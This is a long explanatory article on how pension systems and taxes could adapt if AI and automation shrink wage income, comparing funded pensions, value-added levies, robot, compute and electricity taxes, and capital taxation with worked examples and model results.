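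In the most disruptive AI scenarios, there would be 3 million more people of retirement age and 6 million fewer people in the workforce by 2036, according to Bove (2026) in *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*. If those changes were applied to Social Security today, with its 71 million beneficiaries and 185 million workers, the number of beneficiaries per 100 workers would rise from 38 to 41. Under the pay-as-you-go formula, benefits would then cost about 16.5% of taxable wages instead of 15.4%.

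Health care is harder to predict than pensions. In an earlier Brookings paper, Harris, Mehrotra and So (2025) estimated that AI's effect on programmes for older people could raise the annual deficit in 2044 by as much as 1.63% of GDP or lower it by as much as 0.82%. The result depends on whether AI mostly lengthens lives, makes treatment cheaper, or changes how much treatment people need.

All these calculations assume that the income workers lose turns up somewhere the government can tax it. In *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Price and Suresh (2026) question this assumption. If a few companies control AI, most of the lost wages become profits, and corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the taxes on labour. But if competition drives the price of AI down to its running cost, there may be little extra profit, because the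 gains go to customers through lower prices. The government then collects less from both wages and profits.

Falling prices would be especially awkward for Social Security. Pensions already being paid stay the same in dollars when prices fall, so pensioners would be able to buy more each year, while the wages that fund those pensions could shrink in dollars.

### Who gains from funded pensions

A funded pension gives its members a claim on capital income, so it can gain from the same shift that damages a pay-as-you-go pension. Suppose pension funds in the example economy own 22.5% of all capital. Before automation, they earn 9 a year from it, the same amount that contributions provided. If they still own 22.5% after automation, they earn 40.5, while a pay-as-you-go pension that followed wages would pay 3.

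The funds keep their 22.5% share only if they also own 22.5% of the new machines. If other investors paid for all the new machines and the old assets still earned 40, the funds would still receive 9. If the new machines made the old assets obsolete, the funds would receive less. For example, a pension fund with shares in call centres and translation agencies could lose money in an AI boom.

Much of the new wealth may also be out of reach of ordinary savers. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel that companies not listed on a stock exchange hold 19% of US corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Someone whose retirement account tracks the stock market owns none of those companies until they go public, and by then earlier investors may have taken most of the gain.

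Savers' returns depend as much on when they bought as on what they own. Suppose a share pays $5 a year and investors want a 5% return, so it costs $100. If they come to expect $10 a year, the price rises to $200. A 60-year-old who already owns the share sees its value double. A 25-year-old who buys it the next day pays $200 for $10 a year and earns the same 5%. If the higher profits never arrive, the price falls back to $100 and the younger saver loses half their money.

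Funded pensions therefore do most for people who are already well into their careers, had decent pay and put part of it into shares. They do little for people who earned too little to save, and less for people who lose the chance to earn wages before their careers begin. Ireland's new scheme, for example, automatically enrols employees who earn more than €20,000 a year and have no other pension, which leaves out anyone who cannot find a job.

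Pensioners with such savings also bear the risk that markets fall when they need the money. A worker who retires with $400,000 in shares just before a 40% fall has $240,000 left to live on. In a defined-benefit scheme, which promises a set pension, the employer or the fund absorbs losses like this. The Netherlands has passed a law replacing its defined-benefit system with one based on contributions, which ties pensions more closely to investment returns. Savers can reduce this risk by holding more bonds as they get older, but then they own less of the capital whose income is growing.

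Moving a country from pay-as-you-go to funded pensions takes decades, and people working during that time pay twice, once for current pensioners and once for themselves. In the example economy, they would have to make the second contribution from wages that were already falling. A government could buy the pension assets for them, through a state fund or individual accounts.

Social Security already has a reserve fund, but it would gain little from a rising capital share. The Treasury invests all of it in US government securities, which pay interest but give no claim on company profits. Higher interest rates would help a little. In Shin's model, raising rates by 0.3 percentage points shrinks the 75-year funding gap from 4.20% to 4.06% of taxable wages.

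Governments tax capital in retirement accounts lightly or not at all, so as these accounts hold more capital, less tax revenue is available to pay for everyone else's pensions. This is one reason the Budget Lab expects an AI boom to raise little revenue.

### Widening the contribution base

The simplest way to keep a pay-as-you-go pension going as wages shrink is to fund it at least partly from general taxes, which also fall on other income. Denmark pays its basic state pension this way. If capital income is 40% of GDP, as in the example before automation, an extra tax of just under 4% on it would raise 1.5% of GDP, enough to close the 75-year gap in Social Security, provided the tax did not discourage much investment.

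US law does not allow Social Security to borrow or draw on general revenue to cover a shortfall, apart from income tax on some pensioners' benefits, which brought in $58 billion in 2025. According to the INET article, the program was never designed to tax capital gains, dividends or business income.

Many supporters of Social Security would want to keep funding it through payroll taxes. Americans tend to regard it as something they have earned by paying in, and Dynan and colleagues think this gives it political protection that other benefits lack. They consider abolishing payroll taxes, which would make it about 15% cheaper to employ someone and so encourage hiring. But they warn that replacing the money from general revenue would undermine the idea of an earned benefit. The government would also still have to record people's earnings to calculate their pensions, even though nobody would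 be paying contributions on them.

Austria and Germany have debated charging employer contributions on the value a business adds instead of on wages alone. This value-added levy would also cover profits, interest and the cost of wear on machines. Alfred Dallinger, Austria's social affairs minister, campaigned for such a levy in the 1980s, and Chancellor Christian Kern revived the idea in 2016. German Social Democrats and trade unionists have argued for versions of it since the late 1970s. Opponents called it a machine tax, and neither country adopted it.

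For example, two bakeries might each add $200,000 of value a year. The first pays $140,000 in wages, and the second, which is highly automated, pays $40,000. A 15% pension contribution on wages costs the first bakery $21,000 and the second $6,000. A 6.75% levy on value added would raise the same total, with each bakery paying $13,500. This would make it cheaper for the first bakery to keep its staff and give the second less reason to automate further.

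The base also grows with output. In the example economy, a 9% levy on value added raises 9 before automation and 18 afterwards. Pensions could double along with output without a change in the rate or a new law.

The main objection to the levy is that it may reduce investment. It takes part of the normal return on a machine as well as any rent, so firms may buy fewer machines, and workers who use machines would become less productive. Capital-intensive businesses such as power stations would pay much more than now even if they had not replaced any workers, while labour-intensive ones such as care homes would pay less.

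AI creates a further problem that did not arise in the debates of the 1980s. If an insurer replaces staff who cost $100,000 with an AI service rented from a foreign company for $60,000, the subscription counts as a bought-in supply. The insurer's value added therefore falls by $60,000, and the supplier's value added arises in another country. The levy still applies to the $40,000 that the insurer saves, unlike a contribution on wages, but it no longer applies to the other $60,000. Value added tax avoids this loss because it taxes the full price that the final customer pays, wherever the work took place.

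There is also disagreement over whether to make such a change now, before wages have shrunk much further. ITIF advises governments not to change the tax base on the assumption that labour income will decline, and to focus instead on spreading AI through the economy and retraining workers. *Social Reforms in the AI Transformation* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026), from the German think tank cep, proposes a law that would let governments wait while monitoring the effects of AI. It would require regular checks on whether AI is reducing the wage share and the contribution base, and would automatically start a review of the system if either crossed a set threshold. Germany's social insurance schemes already expect to be more than €50 billion short in 2027.

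Parliament could ignore the findings of a review triggered when the wage share crosses a threshold, and the review may also come late. Küsters and Kullas argue that AI at first reduces hiring, especially of beginners, and that ordinary labour statistics barely show this, so the wage share could cross the threshold years after the damage began. To shorten the delay, they propose separate national accounts for AI and early-warning figures on recruitment.

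Some countries adjust pensions automatically. Japan's mechanism responds to life expectancy and the number of contributors, which has helped keep projected spending down as the population ages. It suits a country that has less to share out because it has fewer workers. If automation reduced the number of contributors while output kept rising, the mechanism would cut pensions even as the country became better able to afford them.

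## Taxes on robots and computing hardware

A robot tax charges businesses that replace people with machines, whereas a levy on value added spreads the cost of pensions over every business. The best-known supporter of a robot tax is Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, who proposed it in 2017 and returned to it in an essay in August 2026. In an interview in late September, he suggested defining a unit of labour and charging FICA, the payroll tax that pays for Social Security and Medicare, "independent of whether that's delivered by a human or robot", according to The News International's *Bill Gates has a plan for AI taking human jobs* (2026).

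Gates wants the tax to raise money for retraining and the safety net, and also to slow the replacement of workers. These aims conflict, because if the tax is high enough to save a job, the company doesn't buy the machine and the government collects nothing from it.

### What the government could charge for

Suppose a warehouse pays a picker $50,000 a year and is considering a $100,000 robot that would do the same work for five years. The government could tax the robot in at least four ways:

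- A levy per machine, at 3% of the price, would cost the warehouse $3,000 once.
- Gates's payroll-equivalent charge would cost $7,650 a year, because the employer's and worker's halves of FICA add up to 15.3%. Over the robot's life that is $38,250.
- The government could refuse a deduction. Companies normally subtract the cost of equipment from their taxable profit, which at the US corporate rate of 21% saves this warehouse $21,000.
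- A compute tax falls on AI chips or on the calculations they perform. If chips made up $10,000 of the robot's price, a 10% tax would cost $1,000. The tax would weigh much more on AI that does office work, where computing is a large part of the cost.

*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, also considers a levy on companies whose automation leads to layoffs. It rates this levy as hard to audit, and a compute tax as easy to audit but risky for innovation. A layoff levy also favours newcomers, because the warehouse would pay for dismissing its picker while a rival that opened with robots instead of pickers would pay nothing.

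The revenue from Gates's version depends on how many workers the machines are counted as replacing. Suppose 20 of the 60 workers in the example economy keep their jobs at the old wage of 1. Pension contributions, at 15% of wages, fall from 9 to 3. If owners paid 15% on the wages of the 40 lost jobs, they would contribute 6 and pensioners would get what they got before. But output has doubled, and producing it at the old productivity would take 120 workers. If the tax office counted the machines as the other 100 workers, owners would pay 15, and pensions could double too. Both counts are reasonable readings of Gates's proposal, but the second raises two and a half times as much. The tax also gets harder to calculate every year, because nobody knows what a job would pay once people have stopped doing it.

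### The case for leaving machines untaxed

Economists usually start from the production efficiency theorem, which Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. They showed that a government should not tax the goods that firms use to make other goods, even if all its other taxes do some damage. It should tax what people earn and buy, and let firms produce in the cheapest way.

For example, a laundry needs ten hours of work to iron 100 sheets, which costs $200 at $20 an hour. A pressing machine does the same job for $150. If the laundry uses the machine, the worker can spend the ten hours on something else that customers value at $200. The sheets still get ironed, and the economy gains $200 of other work for the $150 spent on the machine, so it is $50 better off.

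Suppose the government charges $60 for every 100 sheets that a machine presses. Using the machine then costs $210, so the laundry goes back to ironing by hand. The $50 gain disappears and the government collects nothing. A tax of $10 on every 100 sheets, however the laundry irons them, would not affect the choice of method. It would raise $10, so the government could use part of the $50 gain to help the worker.

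A $30 charge would raise money from this laundry without changing its decision. But another laundry, whose machine costs $180, would stop using the machine.

The example also assumes that the worker finds other work worth $20 an hour. If the best alternative were worth $12, the machine would still save the laundry $50, but the economy would spend $150 to free up work worth $120. Unless the worker's pay at the laundry fell first, the laundry would automate when it should not. The size of the gain and the case for the theorem both depend on how well displaced workers do next.

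Michel applies the theorem to taxes on chips, data centres and their power supply. A hospital might buy its scheduling software from a firm that uses an AI coding service, which rents chips. A tax on the chips raises costs at every stage and ends up in the price of treatment. The amount it adds depends on how many stages used AI, which has little to do with how much the patient can afford or how many workers lost their jobs.

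### When a small tax can help lower-paid workers

The theorem assumes that the government can tax each kind of worker at a different rate. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) points out that real governments cannot do this, because they see how much people earn but not what kind of worker they are.

Suppose an engineer earns $100 an hour and a clerk earns $25, or $50,000 for 2,000 hours of work. If the government pays generous support to everyone who earns $50,000, the engineer can qualify by working only 500 hours. That limits how generous the government can be. If a robot tax raised the clerk's pay to $30 and cut the engineer's to $80, the engineer would have to work 750 hours to match the clerk's income. Working less to qualify for the clerk's support would be less attractive, so the government could give clerks more.

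Rebelo and colleagues model two groups of workers, routine and non-routine. "Robots" are anything that replaces routine workers and makes non-routine workers more productive, so they include much software. People choose an occupation before they start work and cannot change it later. Robots get cheaper each decade.

The best robot tax in this model is highest at the start and falls to zero after three decades. Older routine workers chose their occupation before the robots arrived, so the government can help them without influencing anyone's choice of career. But if it promised to protect routine pay forever, more young people would train for jobs that robots were about to take. It therefore stops taxing robots when the older workers retire. Rebelo and colleagues warn that this works only if the government keeps its word, because in every later decade it would be tempted to bring the tax back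 for the routine workers of that time.

In an alternative version with an equal payment to everyone, a robot tax is worthwhile only while automation is partial, because it helps routine workers by raising their wages and cannot do that if none of them have jobs.

This case differs from Gates's because automation increases total tax revenue in the model, so the government does not need a robot tax to replace lost taxes on wages. The tax also raises little. If firms in the example economy spent 40 of the 200 they produce on new machines, the model's initial rate of 5.1% would bring in about 2, a third of the shortfall in the old pensions.

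*Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, by Costinot and Werning, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a detailed model. It derives formulas for the best tax from evidence of how robots affect the wages of different workers. It also suggests that the tax may shrink as automation deepens, even while inequality rises. The tax depends on how much one more robot changes wages, and that effect can get smaller while the total damage keeps growing. Thuemmel separates manual jobs that are hard to automate from routine and professional ones, and also finds that the best tax is small.

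Models from 2026 disagree about whether the robot tax rate should be above zero. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) uses a model of the US economy with skilled workers, unskilled workers and a top 1% who own the capital. When automation equipment becomes 50% more productive in this model, the best robot tax rate is zero, because a tax would discourage investment too much. The best rate rises above zero if automation is much faster or robots can replace unskilled workers much more easily.

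| | Best tax on robots |
|---|---|
| Rebelo and colleagues | 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% from 2028, 0.6% from 2038, then zero |
| Costinot and Werning | 1% to 3.7% of robots' value |
| Thuemmel | 1% at most |
| *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, main case | Zero |
| The same model, robots 200% more productive | 1% a year |
| The same model, robots replace workers extremely easily | Close to 10% a year |

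The range for Costinot and Werning comes from MIT's *Should we tax robots?*, an article about their study.

The zero rate in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* conflicts less with the work of Rebelo and colleagues than it seems to. The paper compares economies that have finished adjusting to automation, and Rebelo and colleagues also find that the best rate is zero in the long run. Their case for a tax concerns the decades of transition. The newer model also gives the same value to a 1% gain for an unskilled worker as to a 1% gain for a skilled one. Unskilled workers in the model benefit from a small robot tax, so a government that gave more weight to their gains would choose a higher rate.

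Gates's charge on the warehouse is 7.65% of the robot's price a year, or 38% over the robot's life. Only the last row of the table, where robots replace workers extremely easily, supports a tax that high. However, most of the models were designed for an economy where robots take routine jobs and everyone else gains.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, model AI that replaces office workers and find that the best policy depends on how it affects pay gaps. While an accountant earns more than a plumber, AI that does accounting narrows the gap, so the government should subsidise it. Once AI has cut accountants' pay so far that they consider becoming plumbers, more AI widens the gap, so the government should tax it. Adding a universal basic income changes neither conclusion. The model shows whether to tax or subsidise AI but not at what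 rate, and a government would have trouble telling when to switch.

### The spending that layoffs destroy

These arguments are all about sharing income between workers, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that a tax on automation could make companies richer too. Workers are also customers, so layoffs reduce sales. A company that lays people off keeps all the savings on wages, but its competitors lose most of those sales.

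In a version of their model with round numbers, seven firms compete in one industry. A worker costs $100 per task and AI costs $30, so automating a task saves $70. Displaced workers replace 30% of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits, and people spend half of their income on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore reduces spending on those products by 0.5 × 0.7 × $100 = $35. The seven firms share sales equally, so the firm that automates loses only $5 of this and its rivals together lose the other $30.

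Fitting AI into a firm's work also costs money. Suppose the cost rises evenly from almost nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest. Before this cost, a firm gains $70 − $5 = $65 from automating a task, so it automates the 65% of tasks that cost less than that to fit. If the seven firms decided together, they would subtract the whole $35 instead of $5, leaving a gain of $70 − $35 = $35, and would automate only 35% of tasks.

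| | Tasks automated | Change in profit per task | Workers' income (100 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0% | $0 | 100 |
| Each firm decides alone | 65% | +$1.63 | 54.5 |
| Firms decide together | 35% | +$6.13 | 75.5 |
| $15 charge per automated task | 50% | +$5.00 | 65 |
| $30 charge per automated task | 35% | +$6.13 | 75.5 |

The last two rows assume that the government returns the money to firms in equal shares. A charge of $30 makes each firm pay for the sales its rivals lose when it automates, so it automates only as much as all seven firms would have chosen together. In general the right charge is ℓ × (1 − 1/N), where ℓ is the spending lost per automated task and N is the number of firms. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed charging people for the harm they do to others. A charge half the right size still recovers three quarters of the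 lost profit.

Firms cannot solve the problem by promising each other to automate less. Each firm earns more by automating 65% whatever the other six do, so it would gain by breaking its promise. Competition makes the problem worse because each firm bears a smaller share of the damage when there are more of them. A monopolist would bear all of the damage and would automate the right amount.

A tax on profits does not help. If the government takes a quarter of all profit, the choice that earns the firm the most before tax also earns it the most after tax, so it still automates 65%. A basic income paid to everyone does not change the choice, because it raises sales for every firm by the same amount, whether or not the firm automates. It may also attract new firms to the industry and so increase automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say this applies to the payment in their model, not to every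 kind of basic income. They expect basic income to be useful alongside the automation tax because it protects living standards.

Other policies, such as retraining, severance pay and wage insurance, partly work because they limit the fall in spending when workers are laid off. Giving workers shares in their company has a similar effect, but firms would not do it voluntarily. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, spending would rise with automation. Firms would then automate too little, and the government should subsidise automation.

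Whether owners gain from the tax depends on who gets the revenue. A tax of $30 per automated task raises an average of $10.50 per task across the industry, including tasks that aren't automated. If the government kept this money, firms would be $6 per task worse off than with no tax. If it paid the money to displaced workers, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prefer, firms would get some of it back as sales.

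The model also simplifies a good deal. In its main version, owners spend nothing on the industry's products. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let owners spend some of their income on them, the problem becomes smaller. In reality owners also invest, and the money one industry loses may go to another as orders for data centres. The model has no central bank, which would normally cut interest rates if spending fell. Its firms always produce and sell the same quantity, so a fall in spending lowers prices and leaves no goods unsold. The trap is a good reason to worry about an economy where many industries lay people off at once and owners save most of the gains. It is weaker evidence that this is happening, or that automation makes a country poorer.

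### Whether the tax code already favours machines

A robot tax is simpler to justify if existing taxes push companies towards machines. *Position* defines a robot tax as a way to restore neutrality between human and automated labour. Michel reports the best-known estimate, in which the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo put the effective US tax rate at about 25% on labour and about 5% on equipment and software.

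At those rates, a worker who wants $75 after tax for a job costs the company $100. A machine whose owners want $80 after tax costs the company about $84. The company buys the machine, although the worker would have been cheaper if neither were taxed.

Michel thinks the comparison is wrong, mainly because of how it treats deductions. Since a 2025 tax law, a US company can deduct the full price of equipment in the year it buys it. Suppose a company buys a $100,000 machine that brings in $106,000 a year later. The deduction saves $21,000 in tax at once, so the company has put in $79,000 of its own. The next year it pays 21% of $106,000 in tax and keeps $83,740, which is a 6% return on $79,000, the same return it would have earned without the tax. The government has in effect paid for about a fifth of the machine and taken about a fifth of the income. Michel argues that this is equal treatment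 and not a subsidy, because a company that hires a worker can deduct the wages in the same way.

Companies pay payroll tax for workers but not for machines. Economists generally assume that workers bear this tax through lower wages. If so, it does not raise the total cost of employing a worker. Michel cites estimates that average tax rates on corporate investment, including what shareholders pay, are between the mid-20s and the mid-30s in percent, compared with an average federal rate of 17% on labour.

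Much of this disagreement is about what to measure. The higher estimates of the tax on investment include the tax on large profits, while a company deciding whether to buy one more machine cares about the tax on a normal return. That tax is low in every estimate. Rebelo and colleagues put the effective rate on robots at 1.8% after the 2017 US tax reform, and Dynan and colleagues use about 10% for new investment, including shareholders' taxes. Michel does not dispute this, but thinks a good tax system would not tax normal returns at all. Whether the gap between taxes on machines and taxes on labor leads companies to automate too much depends on whether workers accept lower pay when payroll taxes rise. Where a minimum wage or a union contract stops pay from falling, the company bears the payroll tax and has a reason to buy the machine.

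*Automation and Taxation* (2021) found no sign that tax changes drove excessive automation in Europe. Even if the tax system does favor machines over workers, a government could correct this by taxing work less instead of taxing machines more.

### South Korea, Europe and the definition of a robot

No country has adopted Gates's charge. The closest policy is a South Korean reform that many people call the first robot tax. In 2017 the government announced a cut of up to two percentage points in a tax credit for companies that invest in automation equipment. A company that bought $1 million of robots would lose at most $20,000. The reform reduced a subsidy and created no new tax, but its effect on the buyer is the same as a levy of up to 2%, which is within the range that Costinot and Werning recommend.

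*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) mentions only one evaluation of the Korean policy, which suggested that it might be a cost-effective way to create jobs. That is encouraging, but a single study of such a small change is weak evidence for a charge nearly twenty times as large.

In February 2017, the European Parliament called for common European rules on robots but rejected a proposal to tax robot owners to fund support and retraining for displaced workers. Gates's original interview came out the day after the vote.

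A tax on robots needs a legal definition of a robot, which Marwala (2018) argues in *On Robot Revolution and Taxation* is very hard to write. A welding arm in a car factory is clearly a robot, but dishwashers, cash machines and spreadsheets also do work that people used to do. If the law taxed machines with at least three moving joints, manufacturers would sell machines with two. If it taxed everything that saves labour, it would cover almost all equipment, which is why Marwala concludes that taxing robots amounts to raising corporate tax. The two are not quite the same, because a levy on every machine takes part of the normal return on investment, which a corporate tax with full deductions leaves untaxed.

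*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) gives a more favourable assessment of taxing physical robots. Inspectors can count the robots in a factory, and owners cannot easily move them abroad, so in its simulation the tax is easy to collect and hard to avoid. But much of the income from automation goes to whoever supplies the AI and can leave the country as a licence fee, so the robot tax is a useful addition to other taxes but cannot be the main one. This result depends on how the simulation divides the economy between robots and AI.

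Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect the problem to be smaller for AI, because a tax office can check companies' purchase records against their payrolls. The records would show how much a company spent on AI, but not whether the AI replaced anyone. A law firm might buy the same subscription to lay off five assistants or to let them finish work earlier.

### Taxing the chips

A compute tax applies to the hardware that all AI runs on, so governments do not have to determine which machines replaced workers. According to Michel, its supporters include former US presidential candidate Andrew Yang and Nobel laureate economist Simon Johnson, who sees the tax as a way to slow automation.

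A tax on robots and computing hardware would not raise much yet. Michel cites an optimistic forecast that AI spending will reach $1.4 trillion next year. If nobody cut back, a 10% tax on all of it would raise $140 billion, about 8% of what US Social Security pays out. Even a 100% tax would not have covered last year's federal deficit. But companies would cut back, or build their data centres in other countries.

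The tax base could grow a great deal, though. Growiec and colleagues consider a case of full automation in which nearly all income goes to the owners of chips and robots. The base of a tax on this hardware would then grow every year, while the base of a tax on the use of AI software would shrink. Growiec and colleagues conclude that taxing hardware and paying out the revenue as a basic income can bring a lasting reduction in inequality in such an economy.

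Albrecht, whom Michel quotes, draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. If machines can easily replace workers and are easy to move, taxing them drives investment away and leaves the remaining workers with fewer tools and lower pay. This is a strong argument against one country taxing machines alone today, when most people still work with them. It is weaker in an economy where wages are a small part of income, because there is less pay to protect.

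Governments could also cap the production of robots and computing hardware and auction tradable permits to companies. Growiec and colleagues describe such a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the proceeds go to citizens as a dividend. For owners the permits work much like a tax, but companies pay before they build, which makes it harder to hide hardware or understate income. Countries would have to agree on the cap and monitor each other's factories.

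### Taxing the electricity

Gasteiger, Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *Electricity Use of Automation or How to Tax Robots?*, suggest taxing electricity, which governments already meter. The tax would make robots and AI more expensive to run, and the tax office would not have to define a robot or find out who owns an algorithm.

A tax on electricity discourages automation only if robots use more electricity per dollar invested than ordinary machines do. Otherwise it pushes companies towards robots. Gasteiger and colleagues show that, in their model, the tax discourages automation when the energy intensity of robots divided by that of ordinary machines is greater than one plus the rate of any existing robot tax.

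They estimate that industrial robots do use more electricity per dollar of capital than other machines. An average robot uses 21,915 kWh a year for 14 years and costs perhaps $150,000, which makes 2.05 kWh per dollar. For all the equipment and buildings in US manufacturing, they calculate 1.54 kWh per dollar. But the robot figure covers 14 years of energy use, while the manufacturing figure covers only one. In a single year, the robot uses 0.15 kWh per dollar, about a tenth of the manufacturing figure. The manufacturing figure includes gas and other fuels, so it overstates how much electricity ordinary machines use, but the comparison gives no reason to think that robots use more.

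Gasteiger and colleagues leave the question open for AI, but a rough calculation suggests that an electricity tax would be poorly targeted. Suppose a chip costs $30,000, lasts four years and draws 700 watts continuously. The chip itself costs $7,500 a year, and it uses about 6,100 kWh a year, which costs around $610 at 10 cents per kWh. A tax that doubled the price of electricity would therefore make computing only about 8% more expensive. It would raise costs far more for an aluminium smelter, where electricity is one of the largest expenses, even though the smelter had not replaced any workers.

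The revenue would be modest too. Data centres used 415 terawatt hours in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and Gasteiger and colleagues cite a forecast that this use will double by 2030. A tax of 10 cents per kWh, which would double the price in the example, would have raised about $42 billion in 2024 if it had covered every data centre in the world.

A tax only on data centres would not apply to smelters. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, according to Faivre and Cen. They note that electricity is easy to measure, but it is much harder to tell how much of it runs AI, since the same building may also host email and video. Companies can also move their computing to places with lower taxes. Such a tax may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as paying for the power lines that data centres need.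 As a replacement for taxes on wages, it would cover a few per cent of the cost of one country's pension system.

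## Taxes on capital income and wealth

A tax on all capital income avoids the problem of defining a robot, and its base is much larger than spending on chips or electricity. In the example economy after automation, an extra tax of 8.3% on the owners' income of 180 would pay for pensions that had doubled. This assumes their income stays at 180. If the tax cuts into the normal return, people may build fewer machines, leaving less income to tax.

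### Why many economists would not tax the normal return

A tax on returns takes a bigger share of people's savings the longer they wait to spend them. Suppose a nurse saves $1,000 at 4% a year and the government takes half of the return.

| Years before the nurse spends the money | Savings without the tax | Savings with the tax | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,040 | $1,020 | 2% |
| 10 | $1,480 | $1,219 | 18% |
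| 40 | $4,801 | $2,208 | 54% |
| 100 (left to descendants) | $50,505 | $7,245 | 86% |

Another nurse on the same pay who spends the $1,000 at once pays none of this tax. In 1976 Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed that a government that can tax earnings progressively may have no reason to also tax saving. A tax on saving takes more from high earners only because they save more, and a steeper tax on earnings could take the same amount without discouraging anyone from saving. Their proof assumes that people's choices between goods, and between spending now and later, do not depend on how much they work. Korinek and Lockwood note that economists widely regard this assumption as a reasonable approximation for most goods.

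In the 1980s Kenneth Judd and Christophe Chamley each concluded that governments should eventually stop taxing capital. In Chamley's model, families plan for all their future descendants. The government should tax capital heavily at first, because owners cannot undo the decision to build machines that already exist, and later stop. In Judd's model, workers spend all their pay and owners live on their capital. Even a government that cared only about the workers should eventually stop taxing capital, because the tax leaves workers with fewer machines, which lowers their pay.

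### What a 50% tax does to output and wages

A short formula shows how large the effect could be. Savers want a return of ρ after tax. If the government takes a share τ of the return that remains after depreciation, machines have to earn ρ/(1 − τ) to give savers what they want, plus δ to cover wear. Owners receive a share α of output Y, so each unit of capital K earns αY/K. Setting the two equal gives:

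K/Y = α / (δ + ρ/(1 − τ))

With α = 0.4, δ = 5% and ρ = 4%, capital is worth about 4.4 years of output without the tax. A 50% tax raises the return machines must earn after depreciation from 4% to 8%, which lowers capital to about 3.1 years of output.

Output falls too. If the elasticity of substitution is one, output per worker is proportional to (K/Y)^(α/(1−α)), and here the exponent is two thirds. Output drops from 100 to 78, and wages drop from 60 to 47. Workers would be worse off even if the government gave them all 9.6 of the tax revenue, because 47 plus 9.6 is less than 60.

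These figures compare the economy before the tax with the economy after it has fully adjusted. During the adjustment, people consume more than they otherwise would, because they stop replacing some of the machines that wear out. The capital they run down is worth about two years of the original output. The formula also assumes that savers never accept a return below 4%. If some would save for 3%, capital would shrink by less and owners would bear part of the tax.

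### Where the case for a zero rate is weak

In 2020 Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning showed that a zero tax rate on capital does not follow even from Judd's and Chamley's models. In Judd's model, whether the rate should be zero depends on how readily people move spending from one year to another when returns change, which economists measure with the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. A person who wants $100,000 in 20 years must save $45,600 now at a 4% return but $67,300 at 2%. Someone who sticks to that goal saves more when the government taxes returns.

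If the elasticity is below one, announcing higher taxes for later makes owners save more now, so the best tax rate stays well above zero in the long run. If the elasticity is above one, the best rate falls to zero, but this may take centuries. Korinek and Lockwood consider values below one the most realistic. Chamley's model caps the tax rate, and Straub and Werning found conditions under which the government should keep the rate at that cap forever.

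A permanent tax still reduces capital in the long run, as the formula shows, but Straub and Werning argue that the revenue from the earlier decades can be worth that loss.

Other objections concern assumptions about people and tax offices. Bastani and Waldenström review several:

- If the government taxes wages at 40% and dividends at 15%, the owner of a consultancy will take pay as dividends. Bringing the rates closer together protects the tax on wages.
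- Two people with the same salary may earn very different returns, and only a tax on capital can redistribute between them. If returns rise with the amount invested, the best tax on capital income is higher for most people than the best tax on labour income.
- If new equipment mainly helps skilled workers, taxing capital narrows pay gaps. One model that includes this effect puts the best rate on capital income at 60%, compared with 48% without it.

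In the last model, where people face unpredictable changes in pay, the best rate is 48% even before accounting for skills. Respectable models therefore differ greatly, and a government cannot determine the right tax on capital from economic theory. Most of these arguments also concern an economy where people work for a living.

### When the economy needs no workers

If machines can do everything, output depends only on how many machines there are, and each additional machine adds as much as the first. A tax on capital then slows growth for as long as it lasts, instead of moving the economy to a lower but stable level of output as it would if production still needed workers.

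Suppose capital of 1,000 earns 10% a year after depreciation, and people value consumption next year at 0.96 of consumption this year. This 0.96 is the discount factor, β. With logarithmic utility, which means that an extra 1% of consumption is worth the same to rich and poor, consumption and capital grow each year by a factor of:

β × (1 + (1 − τ) × 10%)

Without a tax, the annual growth factor is 0.96 × 1.10 = 1.056, or growth of 5.6% a year. With a 50% tax, it is 0.96 × 1.05 = 1.008, or 0.8% a year. Growth stops at a tax rate of about 58%. The table assumes that the government pays out the revenue in equal amounts.

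| | Income, no tax | Consumption, no tax | Income, 50% tax | Consumption, 50% tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 44 | 100 | 92 |
| After 15 years | 226 | 100 | 113 | 104 |
| After 30 years | 513 | 226 | 127 | 117 |

At first, people in the taxed economy consume twice as much as people in the untaxed one, because owners invest less. After about 16 years the untaxed economy overtakes the taxed one, and after 30 years its income is four times as large.

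People without capital, however, are much worse off in the untaxed economy, because all its growth goes to owners, while the 50% tax gives everyone a share of 50 from the start. But they would not want the highest possible tax either. At a rate of 25%, the payments would start at 25, but growth would be 3.2% a year, and after about 30 years the payments would be larger than under the 50% tax. The best rate for them depends on how long they are willing to wait.

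### A global tax on large fortunes

Trammell and Patel made the most prominent recent case for taxing capital in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025). They accept that capital accumulation limited itself in the past because machines needed workers, but argue that this limit disappears once machines can work without people.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the US it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The richest 1% own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. Trammell and Patel think the coefficient for income might reach about 0.95 if nearly all income came from capital. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

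Inequality could then keep rising, because rich people tend to save more and can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers. Over a century, $1 million grows to $339 million at 6% a year, but to $51 million at 4%. Poor families would no longer be able to catch up by earning wages.

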